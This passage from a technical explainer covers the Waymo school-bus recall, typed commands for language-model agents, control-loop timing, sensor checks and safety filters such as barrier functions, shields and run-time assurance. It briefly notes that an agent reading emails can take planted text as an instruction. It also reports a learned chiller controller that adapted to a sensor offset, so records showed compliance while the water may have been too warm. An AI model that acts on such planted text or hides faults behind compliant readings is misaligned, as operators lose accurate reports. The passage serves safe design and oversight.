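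It is also unclear whether the car in Austin would have moved without the agent's "No". According to the same letter, a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent replies. If the Austin car would have stayed where it was without the answer, then the agent's reply worked as a command, even though the company calls it advice.

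Markey also asks in his report whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo says the median one-way delay to its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, which is too short to matter here unless this connection was much slower than typical. An image from before the bus extended its arms could have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not published the timing or said what was on the agent's screen.

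### The recall and what followed

By January Waymo had recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a car approached the bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and down the other side.

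Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a conflict between two rules. Cars had to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, but also keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. The second rule caused no such trouble until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

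An engineer who reviewed either rule alone would have found it sensible. The fault appeared without anyone editing the rules, because the change in prediction altered when the second rule applied. Waymo fixed the fault by preventing that rule from overriding the requirement to stay stopped. The company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, for 3,067 driving systems, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

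Incidents continued. Austin's school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports 24 citations by mid-January, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB lists one more incident on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

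In November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours until the software was fixed. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, its transportation director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and two or three more violations followed.

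In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who also questioned the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, disputes that comparison. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither side provides enough data for an outsider to check its claim. Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 citations that Austin's police had issued to all vehicles. But about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, whereas Waymo's cars, which all ran the same software, kept committing violations.

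In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

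NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the following twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by almost 80%. The actual total would help settle this, but NHTSA marked it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an anonymous blog's reading of the filing. Waymo's reply is also weakened by its reliance on citations, which require somebody to record the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars. Citations also depend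 on school buses running, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

| Matter | Established so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange on 12 January | The agent answered "No", and the car then passed the bus | Why the agent gave that answer, and whether the car would have moved without it |
| The car's own sensors | The car stopped for the bus | What they had detected of the lights and stop arms when the car moved off |
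| The fault behind the recall | Waymo's account of the two conflicting rules | Whether it explains every incident before the fix |
| The remedy | Most incidents that NHTSA identified came later | What caused those incidents, and whether the rate fell |

### What a safer exchange would need

The question asked two things at once, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An agent who could not see the signals might also have answered "No". A typed reply would have separate fields for the kind of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, each with "cannot tell" as an option. With three-way communication, the car would also send back what it is about to do, for example "passing a stopped bus on its left", and wait for the agent to confirm.

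A reliable agent is not enough if the car already has good evidence of danger. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the bus is loading at 90%, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time in either direction. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. Nobody should drive past a school bus at those odds. If the car had started at 50%, the same answer would have brought the chance down to 2%. The car's designers therefore have to combine the answer with what the sensors detected, and not let it replace them.

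A second agent who also said "No" would reduce the chance in the example from 16% to 0.4%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent. Two people looking at the same dark or badly timed image may well make the same mistake. A signal from the bus itself would be more independent. School Bus Fleet reports on a HAAS Alert product that uses a transponder on the bus to warn approaching drivers. A car could treat such a signal as proof that a bus is loading, but it should not treat the absence of a signal as proof that no bus is loading, because many buses have no transponder.

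Designers could also make the car accept a remote agent's answer more readily when it calls for more caution than when it calls for less. If an agent reports a school bus that the car has failed to notice, the car should stop. A car that has detected a flashing light or an extended stop arm should refuse an answer that contradicts its sensors and send the case to another person. It is still unknown whether the sensors of the car in Austin contradicted the agent's answer. Refusing contradictory answers does not help when the sensors have missed the signals, and automatic enforcement of the rule by software creates other problems.

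Finally, the car could stay stopped by default until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arms, or leaves. A remote agent's answer alone could not release it. If the wait lasted longer than a few minutes, the car would call a more senior agent. Waymo already has a more experienced team in the US for complex cases.

Staying stopped also has drawbacks. A car that mistakes a broken-down bus for one that is loading could block the road for a long time. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* describes how Waymo's cars froze at dead traffic lights and held up other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo also had reasons for the rule about keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. Staying stopped is a suitable default around a school bus, because the law requires it and the wait is usually short, but on a railway crossing it could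 kill the car's passengers.

Koopman asks who should decide when a company with a known fault must stop operating. The exchange between a car and an agent cannot settle that question. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking data to keep the cars away from buses, and that as far as he knows it did neither.

### Typed commands for language-model agents

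If a language-model agent at the waterworks translated the operator's instructions into commands for the controller, the operator's sentence might be ambiguous, or the agent might turn a clear sentence into the wrong action. The agent should therefore not be able to send free text to the plant. It would fill in the same seven fields as a human operator, and ordinary software would reject the command if an entry was missing, of the wrong type or out of range.

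The field that specifies who may give the command matters more with an agent than with a person. An agent reads maintenance reports and emails, and a language model can mistake a sentence in one of them, such as "the level should be 9 m", for an instruction. The software should take the name of the person giving the command from the operator's login, never from anything the agent writes. For the same reason, confirmations have to come from the operator's screen, where the agent cannot press the button.

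Such checks do not catch every bad command. In the 2025 trial in the Indiana house, a minimum setpoint did not prevent complaints of cold. In the 2026 distillation benchmark, a range limit would have stopped only the unchecked agent's extreme choices, since a setpoint within range can still be a bad one. A command can also be complete and correctly formatted but mean the wrong thing, as many of GPT-4o's planning descriptions did.

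In 2025, the Advanced Light Source had an operator approve every write. This is practical when a person requests an experiment and then reviews one script. But an agent that adjusted the tank's setpoint every minute would send the operator 1,440 approval requests a day, and the operator would soon stop reading them.

It makes more sense to require confirmation only for actions that nobody can undo in time. The agent could move the setpoint between 5 and 7 m without asking, by at most 0.5 m every ten minutes. It would need both limits, because with only the step limit it could raise the setpoint to 9 m in small moves. Opening the inlet during an inspection would always need approval, because the water could reach the platform before the valve closed again.

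The request for approval should state the effect of the command. If customers are drawing 0.2 m³/s, the screen could show "inlet shut, level falls from 6 m to 4 m in 100 seconds". The software could predict this with a virtual replica, like the one NASA's engineers used to check the Mars rover's drives. A replica of the tank needs only one equation and the valve's closing time.

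## How fast and how accurate feedback must be

A virtual replica of the tank predicts a command's effect only as accurately as its equation describes the real tank. Feedback can work with a poorer model, because the controller measures the result and corrects it. Suppose customers draw a steady 0.2 m³/s and a worn inlet valve delivers 20% less than the controller commands. If the waterworks sets the valve to 0.2 m³/s and stops measuring, only 0.16 m³/s comes in, and the level falls from 6 m to 2 m in under 17 minutes. With feedback, the controller could command an extra 0.5 m³/s for every metre the reading is below 6 m. The level then settles at 5.9 m, even if nobody knows the valve is worn, and the integral term of a PID controller would remove the last 10 cm of error.

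The controller does need to know which way the valve works. If the valve is wired backwards, a low reading will shut the inlet and the level will fall further. Delay can have the same effect even when the wiring is correct.

### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose each reading reaches the controller 40 seconds late. The controller opens the inlet fully when the reading is below 6 m and shuts it otherwise, and the valve acts instantly. Demand is still 0.2 m³/s, so the level rises at 0.03 m/s with the inlet open and falls at 0.02 m/s with it shut. If the tank starts at 4 m, the reading is 4.8 m when the water reaches 6 m, and the inlet stays open until the water reaches 7.2 m. The inlet then stays shut until the water has dropped to 5.2 m. The level keeps swinging between 5.2 m and 7.2 m for as long as demand stays the same, and the controller drives the level away from the setpoint for 40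 seconds in each direction.

Engineers describe this with the phase lag, which is the part of a cycle by which a correction trails the error. In degrees, it is

phase lag = 360 × delay × frequency

where the frequency is the number of cycles per second. Liquid Instruments' *Assessing stability in feedback control loops* gives the same rule in radians. A delay of 10 seconds is a lag of 1° on a swing that lasts an hour, but 180° on a swing that lasts 20 seconds, and at 180° the correction points in exactly the wrong direction.

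Half that lag is enough to keep the tank's level swinging. The valve sets how fast the level changes, so the level already trails the inflow by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. For the controller that adds 0.5 m³/s per metre of error, the critical cycle lasts 126 seconds, so a total delay of a quarter of that, 31 seconds, would keep the level swinging indefinitely. University of Illinois' *Lecture 16C* gives the rule of thumb that a loop should stay stable even if the phase is wrong by 45°, which cuts the permissible delay to about 16 seconds. The valve may take 10 of those seconds, leaving less than 6 for the sensor, the network and the controller's calculations.

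A slower controller therefore has to react more gently. If it adds only 0.25 m³/s per metre, it can tolerate twice the delay, but the worn valve holds the level 20 cm below the setpoint instead of 10 cm until the integral term corrects it.

### How often the controller must decide

Stability is not enough if the water must also stay below 9 m. In the worst case, the level passes the controller's shut-off point just after a decision. The water then rises at its full 0.05 m/s until the next decision and for the 10 seconds the valve takes to close. With T seconds between decisions, the controller must act at

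9 − 0.05 × (T + 10) metres.

| Time between decisions | Level at which the controller must shut the inlet |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.45 m |
| 10 s | 8.0 m |
| 30 s | 7.0 m |
| 60 s | 5.5 m |

A controller that decides every 30 seconds gives up the top 2 m of the operating band, or 20 m³ of stored water. One that decides every minute cannot safely hold the level at 6 m with a fully open inlet.

It could open the inlet less. With five minutes between decisions and the water at 6 m, an inflow of up to about 0.097 m³/s would not overflow the tank. But if customers drew the full 0.3 m³/s, the level would fall to 2 m in a little over three minutes, before the next decision. No fixed opening can keep this tank from both overflowing and running low over the full five minutes.

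### What happens between readings

The recording used to illustrate signal temporal logic contained water level readings of 8.6 m and 8.2 m a minute apart. It satisfied the 9 m limit with 0.4 m to spare, but only at the moments of measurement. Between those two readings, the water could have exceeded the limit by rising at 0.05 m/s for 17.5 seconds, to 9.475 m, and then falling at 0.03 m/s for the other 42.5 seconds, to 8.2 m.

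Two equal readings a minute apart can miss a peak 1.125 m higher. If the readings are one second apart, the missed peak is at most 2 cm higher. An engineer who knows how fast the plant can change can calculate how far a peak could rise above the readings and subtract that amount from the limit.

Slow sampling can also hide a repeating fault. The controller that opened the inlet for 56 seconds and then shut it for 56 seconds made the level swing between 6.9 m and 8.3 m. A recorder that took a reading every 112 seconds would measure the level at the same point in each cycle and show it as constant.

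### Slow decisions above fast loops

Large AI models often can't make a decision every second, and many of the decisions people want from them don't need to be made that often. The usual solution is layered control, in which the AI acts as a supervisor and picks setpoints for a faster, simpler control loop. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) explains this division of labour mathematically. The slow layer plans ahead using a simplified model of the plant, while the fast layer handles the plant's full behaviour.

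The slow layer must still allow for the fast layer's tracking error. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Pappas, 2025) gives a method for calculating this error and using it to turn the limits on the plant into tighter limits on the planner. On the tank, a loop that sets the inlet open or shut every second can overshoot its setpoint by 0.55 m and undershoot it by 0.33 m. To keep the water between 2 m and 9 m, the AI may only choose setpoints from 2.33 m to 8.45 m. The AI can then take five minutes over each choice, and if it crashes, the loop keeps holding the last setpoint.

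Setpoints should also change slowly enough for the loop to follow. Raising the water from 4 m to 8 m takes 200 seconds at full demand. An AI that judged its new setpoint after 30 seconds would conclude that the change had hardly worked and might ask for an even higher level.

### Plasma, cooling water and robot arms

How fast feedback must be depends on the system being controlled. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to correct, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed for the first time, on a tokamak called TCV, that a policy trained by reinforcement learning could control the plasma. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for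 Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) reports that a policy shaped the plasma in a Chinese tokamak for 400 milliseconds, alongside conventional PID control.

The most recent of these trials comes from Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*. They trained a policy in a simulator at 1,000 decisions a second and ran it at 4,000 on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, where it followed changing targets. But in a second simulator, the existing controller was more accurate than the policy. On one task, the existing controller's average shape error was 1.9 cm, against 4.5 cm for the policy. Engineers had tuned the existing controller for exactly that operating point.

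Cooling a building is about a million times slower. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an early system that controlled fans and water flow in a large data centre, using a model it had learned through cautious experiments. Google reported in 2018 that it was using AI to control its own data centres. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted that system for the two commercial buildings mentioned at the start, where it used 9% and 13% less energy than the supplier's rule-based controller (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

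An agent controlling a chiller plant received sensor data every five minutes and had one minute to choose 12 settings, mostly setpoints for conventional control loops. It looked only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because each chiller could be switched on and off at most once every two hours. The engineers therefore gave that decision to separate rules. The plant had three layers of control, with the loops, the agent and the rules each running at a different speed.

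Later results for data centres are less clear. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, a standard rule-based controller kept temperatures in the ideal range 77% of the time. A learned controller for the coolant supplied to groups of servers matched that and cut the cooling towers' power use by 8%, but only when it could also move the valves. When it could not, temperatures were in range 65% of the time.

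Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have the hardest timing problem, because the large models that control them are too slow for a moving arm. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) takes 80 milliseconds for each calculation, and in one of its two modes the robot stands idle during that time. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured 150 milliseconds for a widely used model called π0.5. To keep the robot moving, such models output a batch of future movements, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next batch from an image that is already out of date.

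Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured in simulation how delay affects task completion. A small model called SmolVLA completed about 61% of its tasks without delay and 10 to 12% when its observations were 20 steps old. At 50 steps a second, 20 steps is 0.4 seconds, a realistic delay because SmolVLA took about 405 milliseconds per batch on the graphics card used for timing. Over a slow mobile connection to a distant server, even a much faster computer would leave the robot 13 steps behind.

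The best remedy Agouzoul tested was a small extra network that corrects each movement using the latest image. With it, the success rate was about 70% without delay and about 58% with a delay of 20 steps. The success rate fell much more with several other remedies, and *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also finds that methods of this kind degrade substantially at high delay.

Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, builds the layers into the robot itself. Its *Helix* describes the trade-off between vision-language models, which are general but slow, and motor policies, which are fast but narrow. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow model that reasons about goals, a faster one that sets joint positions, and a third that handles balance and contact. The third is a neural network, which the company says replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its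 hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure AI has published no error rates. In a plant, the fast loop is usually the part that engineers can analyse, an advantage Figure AI gives up by using a neural network there.

| System | What the AI decides | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| DIII-D tokamak | Commands to the power supplies for the magnets | 0.25 ms |
| Helix 02 robot, lowest layer | Balance and contact | 1 ms |
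| Helix 02 robot, middle layer | Joint positions | 5 ms |
| π0.5 | A batch of robot movements | 150 ms |
| Cooling plant in two buildings | Setpoints and equipment to run | 5 minutes |

Published speeds can leave out part of the delay. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) gives speeds for its model alone and notes that communication with the robot typically adds 10 to 15 milliseconds. An engineer setting a delay limit should measure from when the sensor takes its reading to when the actuator finishes moving.

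### When the reading is wrong

A controller can only correct the error it measures, so a faster loop follows a false reading more quickly. The 737 MAX showed how dangerous it can be to follow a single faulty sensor. The measured quantity may also be a substitute for the one that matters. A tokamak's operators care about the shape of the plasma, but *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) explains that they cannot measure it directly and must estimate it from magnetic readings.

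Sorokin and colleagues may have run into this problem. In one experiment, the plasma's lower magnetic crossing point was 6.9 cm from its target on the real machine, compared with 2.8 cm in one simulator and 1.0 cm in the other. They suggest that the raw magnetic readings may have a constant offset. The software that normally estimates the shape has been calibrated to allow for it, but their policy bypasses that software.

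Their policy copes much better with missing sensors. During training, they blanked out a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each run. With 33 of 114 sensors disabled in simulation, the policy's average shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained for exactly those failures. But the policy received a neutral value for each missing sensor, and on the real machine staff identified the unavailable sensors before each experiment. It is therefore unclear whether the policy would cope with a sensor that fails unnoticed and keeps sending plausible readings.

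A learned controller can also adapt to a faulty sensor and so hide the error. In one of the buildings, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so the agent learned to give the chillers a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F. The agent could learn from its data how much the sensors differed, but not which was wrong. Luo and colleagues count this behavior as an improvement, which it was if the pipe sensor was correct. If the chiller sensors were correct, the water was 2°F too warm while the records showed full compliance.

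### Checking sensors and detecting drift

Luo and colleagues found missing data, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units in their buildings' records. Software can catch many such faults by comparing each reading with what the plant can physically do. The tank could use the following checks, which assume one reading a second and a small allowance for noise.

| Check | Rule | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
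|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The reading is between 0 and 10 m | A broken wire that reads −2 m | A wrong value within the range |
| Rate | The reading rises by at most 0.05 m and falls by at most 0.03 m each second | A sudden jump | Slow drift |
| Movement | The reading changes when inflow and outflow differ | A stuck sensor | A moving sensor with a constant error |
| Comparison | Two sensors agree to within 0.1 m | Drift in one sensor | The same error in both |

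When two sensors disagree, you can't tell from their readings which is wrong, but with three the controller can use the middle value. If one sticks at 8.5 m while the others read 9.1 m and 9.2 m, the controller uses 9.1 m and shuts the inlet. This fails if two sensors go wrong together, for example because of the same dirt buildup. A float and a pressure gauge are less likely to fail together than two identical floats.

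Checks add delay as well as expense. Averaging the last 21 one-second readings smooths out splashes, but it makes the controller's value 10 seconds old on average. When the water is rising at full speed, that value is half a metre too low.

Slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the level sensor reads 1 cm lower each day. After 50 days, the error has used up the half-metre margin that keeps the tank from overflowing. Flow meters would not reveal the drift, because 1 cm is only 0.1 m³ of water, and at an average demand of 0.15 m³/s a meter with a 1% error is wrong by 130 m³ a day. A fixed float switch at 6 m would work better. Each day, software records the sensor's reading when the water passes the switch, and calls a technician if the last five readings are wrong by more than 5 cm on average. The software would make that call on day 8, when the sensor is wrong by 8 cm.

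The plant's behavior can also drift from its model while every sensor stays accurate. Mineral deposits gradually make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning reverses the effect at once. The tank's inlet valve may also stiffen gradually. Timing every closure with a position switch would reveal the change before it caused an overflow.

Luo and colleagues retrained their agent's model every day, which helped it keep up with such changes. But a model can predict well and still be useless for control. The old rule-based controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so models trained on its records learned to ignore the settings. Their predictions were still accurate because conditions such as the weather explained most of the energy use. The engineers found the fault by comparing the model's prediction for a 0.5°F change in a chiller's setpoint with known physics. They then gave the model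 fewer inputs and trained it only on data from the agent's own varied choices.

### A loop that holds the wrong target

None of these measures helps if the setpoint is wrong. Suppose an operator forgets to lower it from 7 m for an inspection, and the controller starts to flood the inspectors' platform. If someone notices and partly closes a hand valve on the inlet pipe to slow the flooding, the controller registers a low level and opens its own valve further, as it would for any other disturbance that reduced the inflow.

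In the two buildings, people had to correct the targets. The facility managers had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were too strict. The engineers discovered this by comparing the agent's choices with those of the old controller, which had been doing useful things that the new limits prohibited.

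## Enforcing limits while the system runs

In the two commercial buildings, the learning agent returned control to the old rule-based sequence whenever the managers' limits left it no permitted action. This is one way to enforce a constraint during operation. A component that does so is usually called a safety filter. It sits between the controller and the actuator, checks each proposed action, and changes or blocks any that would break a constraint. The filter acts on every command, whereas a cost limit used in training holds only on average.

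Most filters follow one of three designs. A control barrier function restricts actions more tightly as the plant approaches a limit. A shield replaces any action not on a precomputed list, and a Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, b, is a number calculated from the state of the plant. It is positive where the plant is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank's upper limit, b = 9 − L, the distance in metres between the water and the limit. The filter permits an action only if

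db/dt ≥ −αb

where α is a positive rate that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, b may shrink quickly. Close to the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. Even if b always shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it loses the same proportion every second, so it approaches zero without ever reaching it.

The tank's level changes at (u − d)/10, so b changes at −(u − d)/10. With α = 0.01 per second, the condition becomes

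u ≤ d + 0.1(9 − L)

If the filter has no measurement of the outflow d, it has to assume the worst case, that nobody is drawing water. The permitted inflow is then at most 0.1(9 − L).

| Level | Greatest permitted inflow |
|---|---|
| 4 m and below | 0.5 m³/s (no restriction) |
| 6 m | 0.3 m³/s |
| 8 m | 0.1 m³/s |
| 9 m | 0 |

If the policy proposes 0.4 m³/s when the water is at 8 m, the filter sends the valve the nearest permitted value, 0.1 m³/s. It passes a proposal of 0.05 m³/s unchanged. With the inflow at its cap and no demand, the water takes 69 seconds to rise from 8 m to 8.5 m and another 69 seconds to reach 8.75 m.

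A higher rate restricts the policy less but leaves less room for delay. At α = 0.1 per second, the inlet can stay fully open up to 8.5 m. If the valve then responds 10 seconds late, the water peaks at 9.25 m. At 0.01 per second, the same delay does no harm, because the cap falls slowly enough for the valve to keep up.

The designer needs an equation for the plant, a bound on every disturbance, and an assurance that some permitted action always exists. The tank meets the last requirement because shutting the inlet always satisfies the condition. But if the valve leaked 0.05 m³/s when shut, no action would satisfy the condition above 8.5 m. The requirement is harder to meet for an aircraft, which cannot stop descending at once if it is diving steeply just above its minimum altitude. Height above the minimum therefore does not work as a barrier function by itself.

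The filter also fails if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the waterworks installs an outflow meter so that the filter no longer has to assume zero demand. If the meter reads 0.1 m³/s too high on a night when nobody draws water, the filter lets the level creep up towards the rim at 10 m, even though the condition holds at every moment according to its readings.

### Barrier functions on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a form of barrier function on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter used for flight research. They dealt with the aircraft's limited ability to change course by giving the filter a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The filter works in three steps:

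1. It simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, and checks that the path ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre. The share of the backup is zero far from the limits and grows to 100% as the margin runs out.

For the tank, the backup manoeuvre would be shutting the inlet. If the inlet is fully open when shutting begins, the water rises at most another 0.5 m, so the margin to the 9 m limit is 8.5 − L, where L is the current water level in metres. Mixing the commands avoids the abrupt loss of control that a complete switch would cause for a pilot.

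The researchers flew 14 test scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The filter had to enforce limits on g-force, altitude and position, sometimes more than one at once. The position limit was a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft had to stay inside. The pilot tried to break the limits, but the filter enforced them in every test. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of such a filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

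Fourteen successes are encouraging but too few to show that failures are rare. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of difficult cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% (the 95% upper confidence bound). A human flew the aircraft, but the result is relevant to AI because the filter handles a command the same way whether a person or an AI sends it.

Evidence on enforcing limits with an AI in control comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A under a barrier-function filter, and the researchers had to tune the filter's parameters to prevent constraint violations. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes preparations to test a protected neural network in flight. The plan allowed only daytime flights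 using scenarios prepared and simulated in advance, and a human pilot was to fly the aircraft into and out of the test range. Some tests were to use a scripted controller in place of the network, which would help engineers distinguish filter faults from unexpected network behavior.

### Shields

A shield is a table of permitted actions that a computer works out before the system starts. The computer needs a finite model of the plant and a temporal-logic formula. For the tank, suppose the controller decides every 10 seconds whether to open or shut the inlet, and the valve responds 10 seconds later. The formula is G (L ≤ 9), "the level is always at or below 9 m". The calculation goes as follows:

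1. List every combination of water level and valve position.
2. Mark the combinations that break the formula, meaning any level above 9 m.
3. Mark every combination from which the plant could reach a marked one whatever the controller does. An open inlet at 8.6 m is an example, because without demand the water reaches 9.1 m before the valve can shut.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds no more marks. On the tank, this leaves marks on every combination with an open inlet above 8.5 m.
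5. For each unmarked combination, permit only the commands that cannot lead to a marked one.

| Inlet now | Level | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 8 m or less | Open or shut |
| Open | Above 8 m, up to 8.5 m | Shut |
| Shut | 8.5 m or less | Open or shut |
| Shut | Above 8.5 m, up to 9 m | Shut |

During operation, the shield looks up the current row. It passes any permitted command and replaces any other with one from the list.

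A shield can also enforce rules that depend on earlier events. Manganaris and colleagues explain that software can translate every formula of linear temporal logic into an automaton, an abstract machine whose state keeps track of what has happened so far. Suppose the water must stay at or below 4.5 m from the start of an inspection until the operator confirms that everyone has left. The automaton records whether an inspection is under way, and the shield uses a second table during inspections, with every level 4.5 m lower. The waterworks must prevent an inspection from starting while the inlet is open and the water is above 4 m, because no command would be safe.

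A shield's main weakness is that its protection depends on the accuracy of its model. If the waterworks installs the 1.2 m³/s pump but keeps the old table, the shield still permits an open inlet at 8 m. Ten seconds later the water is at 9.2 m, and the shield signals the inlet to close. The water rises another 1.2 m before the valve responds, and the tank overflows.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, describe a related method that also checks the model during operation. In their example, a car learns to drive towards a stationary obstacle. A computer-checked proof gives the distances at which the car may accelerate and those at which it must brake, allowing for a bounded disturbance. For illustration, suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and decides every half second, with a disturbance of up to 1 m/s². It needs more than 40 m to stop, and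 it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 56.6 m away. The learning algorithm can try any action that these rules allow.

A second monitor compares each observed movement with the equations in the proof. On the tank, it would reveal the new pump within seconds, because the water would rise at 0.12 m per second and the model allows at most 0.05.

Once the equations stop matching the system's behavior, the proof no longer applies, and the basic method lets the learner take any action. A refined version rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the model predicts well, and in experiments it returned quickly. Fulton and Platzer do not claim a safety guarantee while the model is wrong. For the tank, shutting the inlet and calling an operator would be safer.

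Shields also become impractical for large systems. A shield for one tank with 100 distinct levels needs only a small table, but ten such tanks connected together have 10²⁰ combinations of levels. Engineers therefore tend to use shields where a coarse model with few states is enough, such as for deciding when a car may change lanes. They tend to use barrier functions where quantities change continuously.

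### Simplex and run-time assurance

A Simplex architecture has a main controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The main controller runs without interference until the system approaches a limit, and then the fallback replaces it completely. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still recover, so the switching point lies well inside the limit.

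For the tank, the fallback could be a rule that shuts the inlet. A monitor that checks the level once a second must switch to the fallback at 8.45 m, the same shut-off point as for a controller that decides once a second. The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If the learned policy regained control as soon as the water fell below 8.45 m, it might reopen the inlet at once, and the valve would keep opening and shutting. Waiting until the water is down to 7 m avoids this.

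In aviation, the same approach is called run-time assurance. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards body ASTM, is written mainly for unmanned aircraft, but its terms apply directly to the tank.

| Term in F3269 | Meaning | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | A component that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks | The learned policy |
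| Predefined bounds | Limits that the system must never cross | 9 m |
| Trigger threshold | The earlier limit at which the monitor acts | 8.45 m |
| Input manager | A component that checks data before the monitor uses them | Range, rate and comparison checks on the sensors |
| Recovery function | The trusted fallback | The rule that shuts the inlet |

Under the standard, everything except the complex function must meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment. Developers can then revise the learned component more easily after certification, since the safety case depends on the parts around it. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components.

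One of the worked examples in the F3269 standard is the system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Such crashes are a major cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The main controller here is a person, which the standard allows.

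Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says the approach aims to keep any surprises that remain in a learned component from affecting the safety of the system. It can do this only within what ASTM calls coverage, the conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can deal with it. A fallback that shuts the inlet does not protect against an overflow fed by a second pipe. Because the fallback rarely acts, it can also deteriorate unnoticed, so it needs regular tests like those for the tank's trip.

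### Filters for language-model agents

Language-model agents often work with software or household objects, for which nobody has an equation like the tank's. These agents' filters usually check actions against written rules or estimate risk from past runs.

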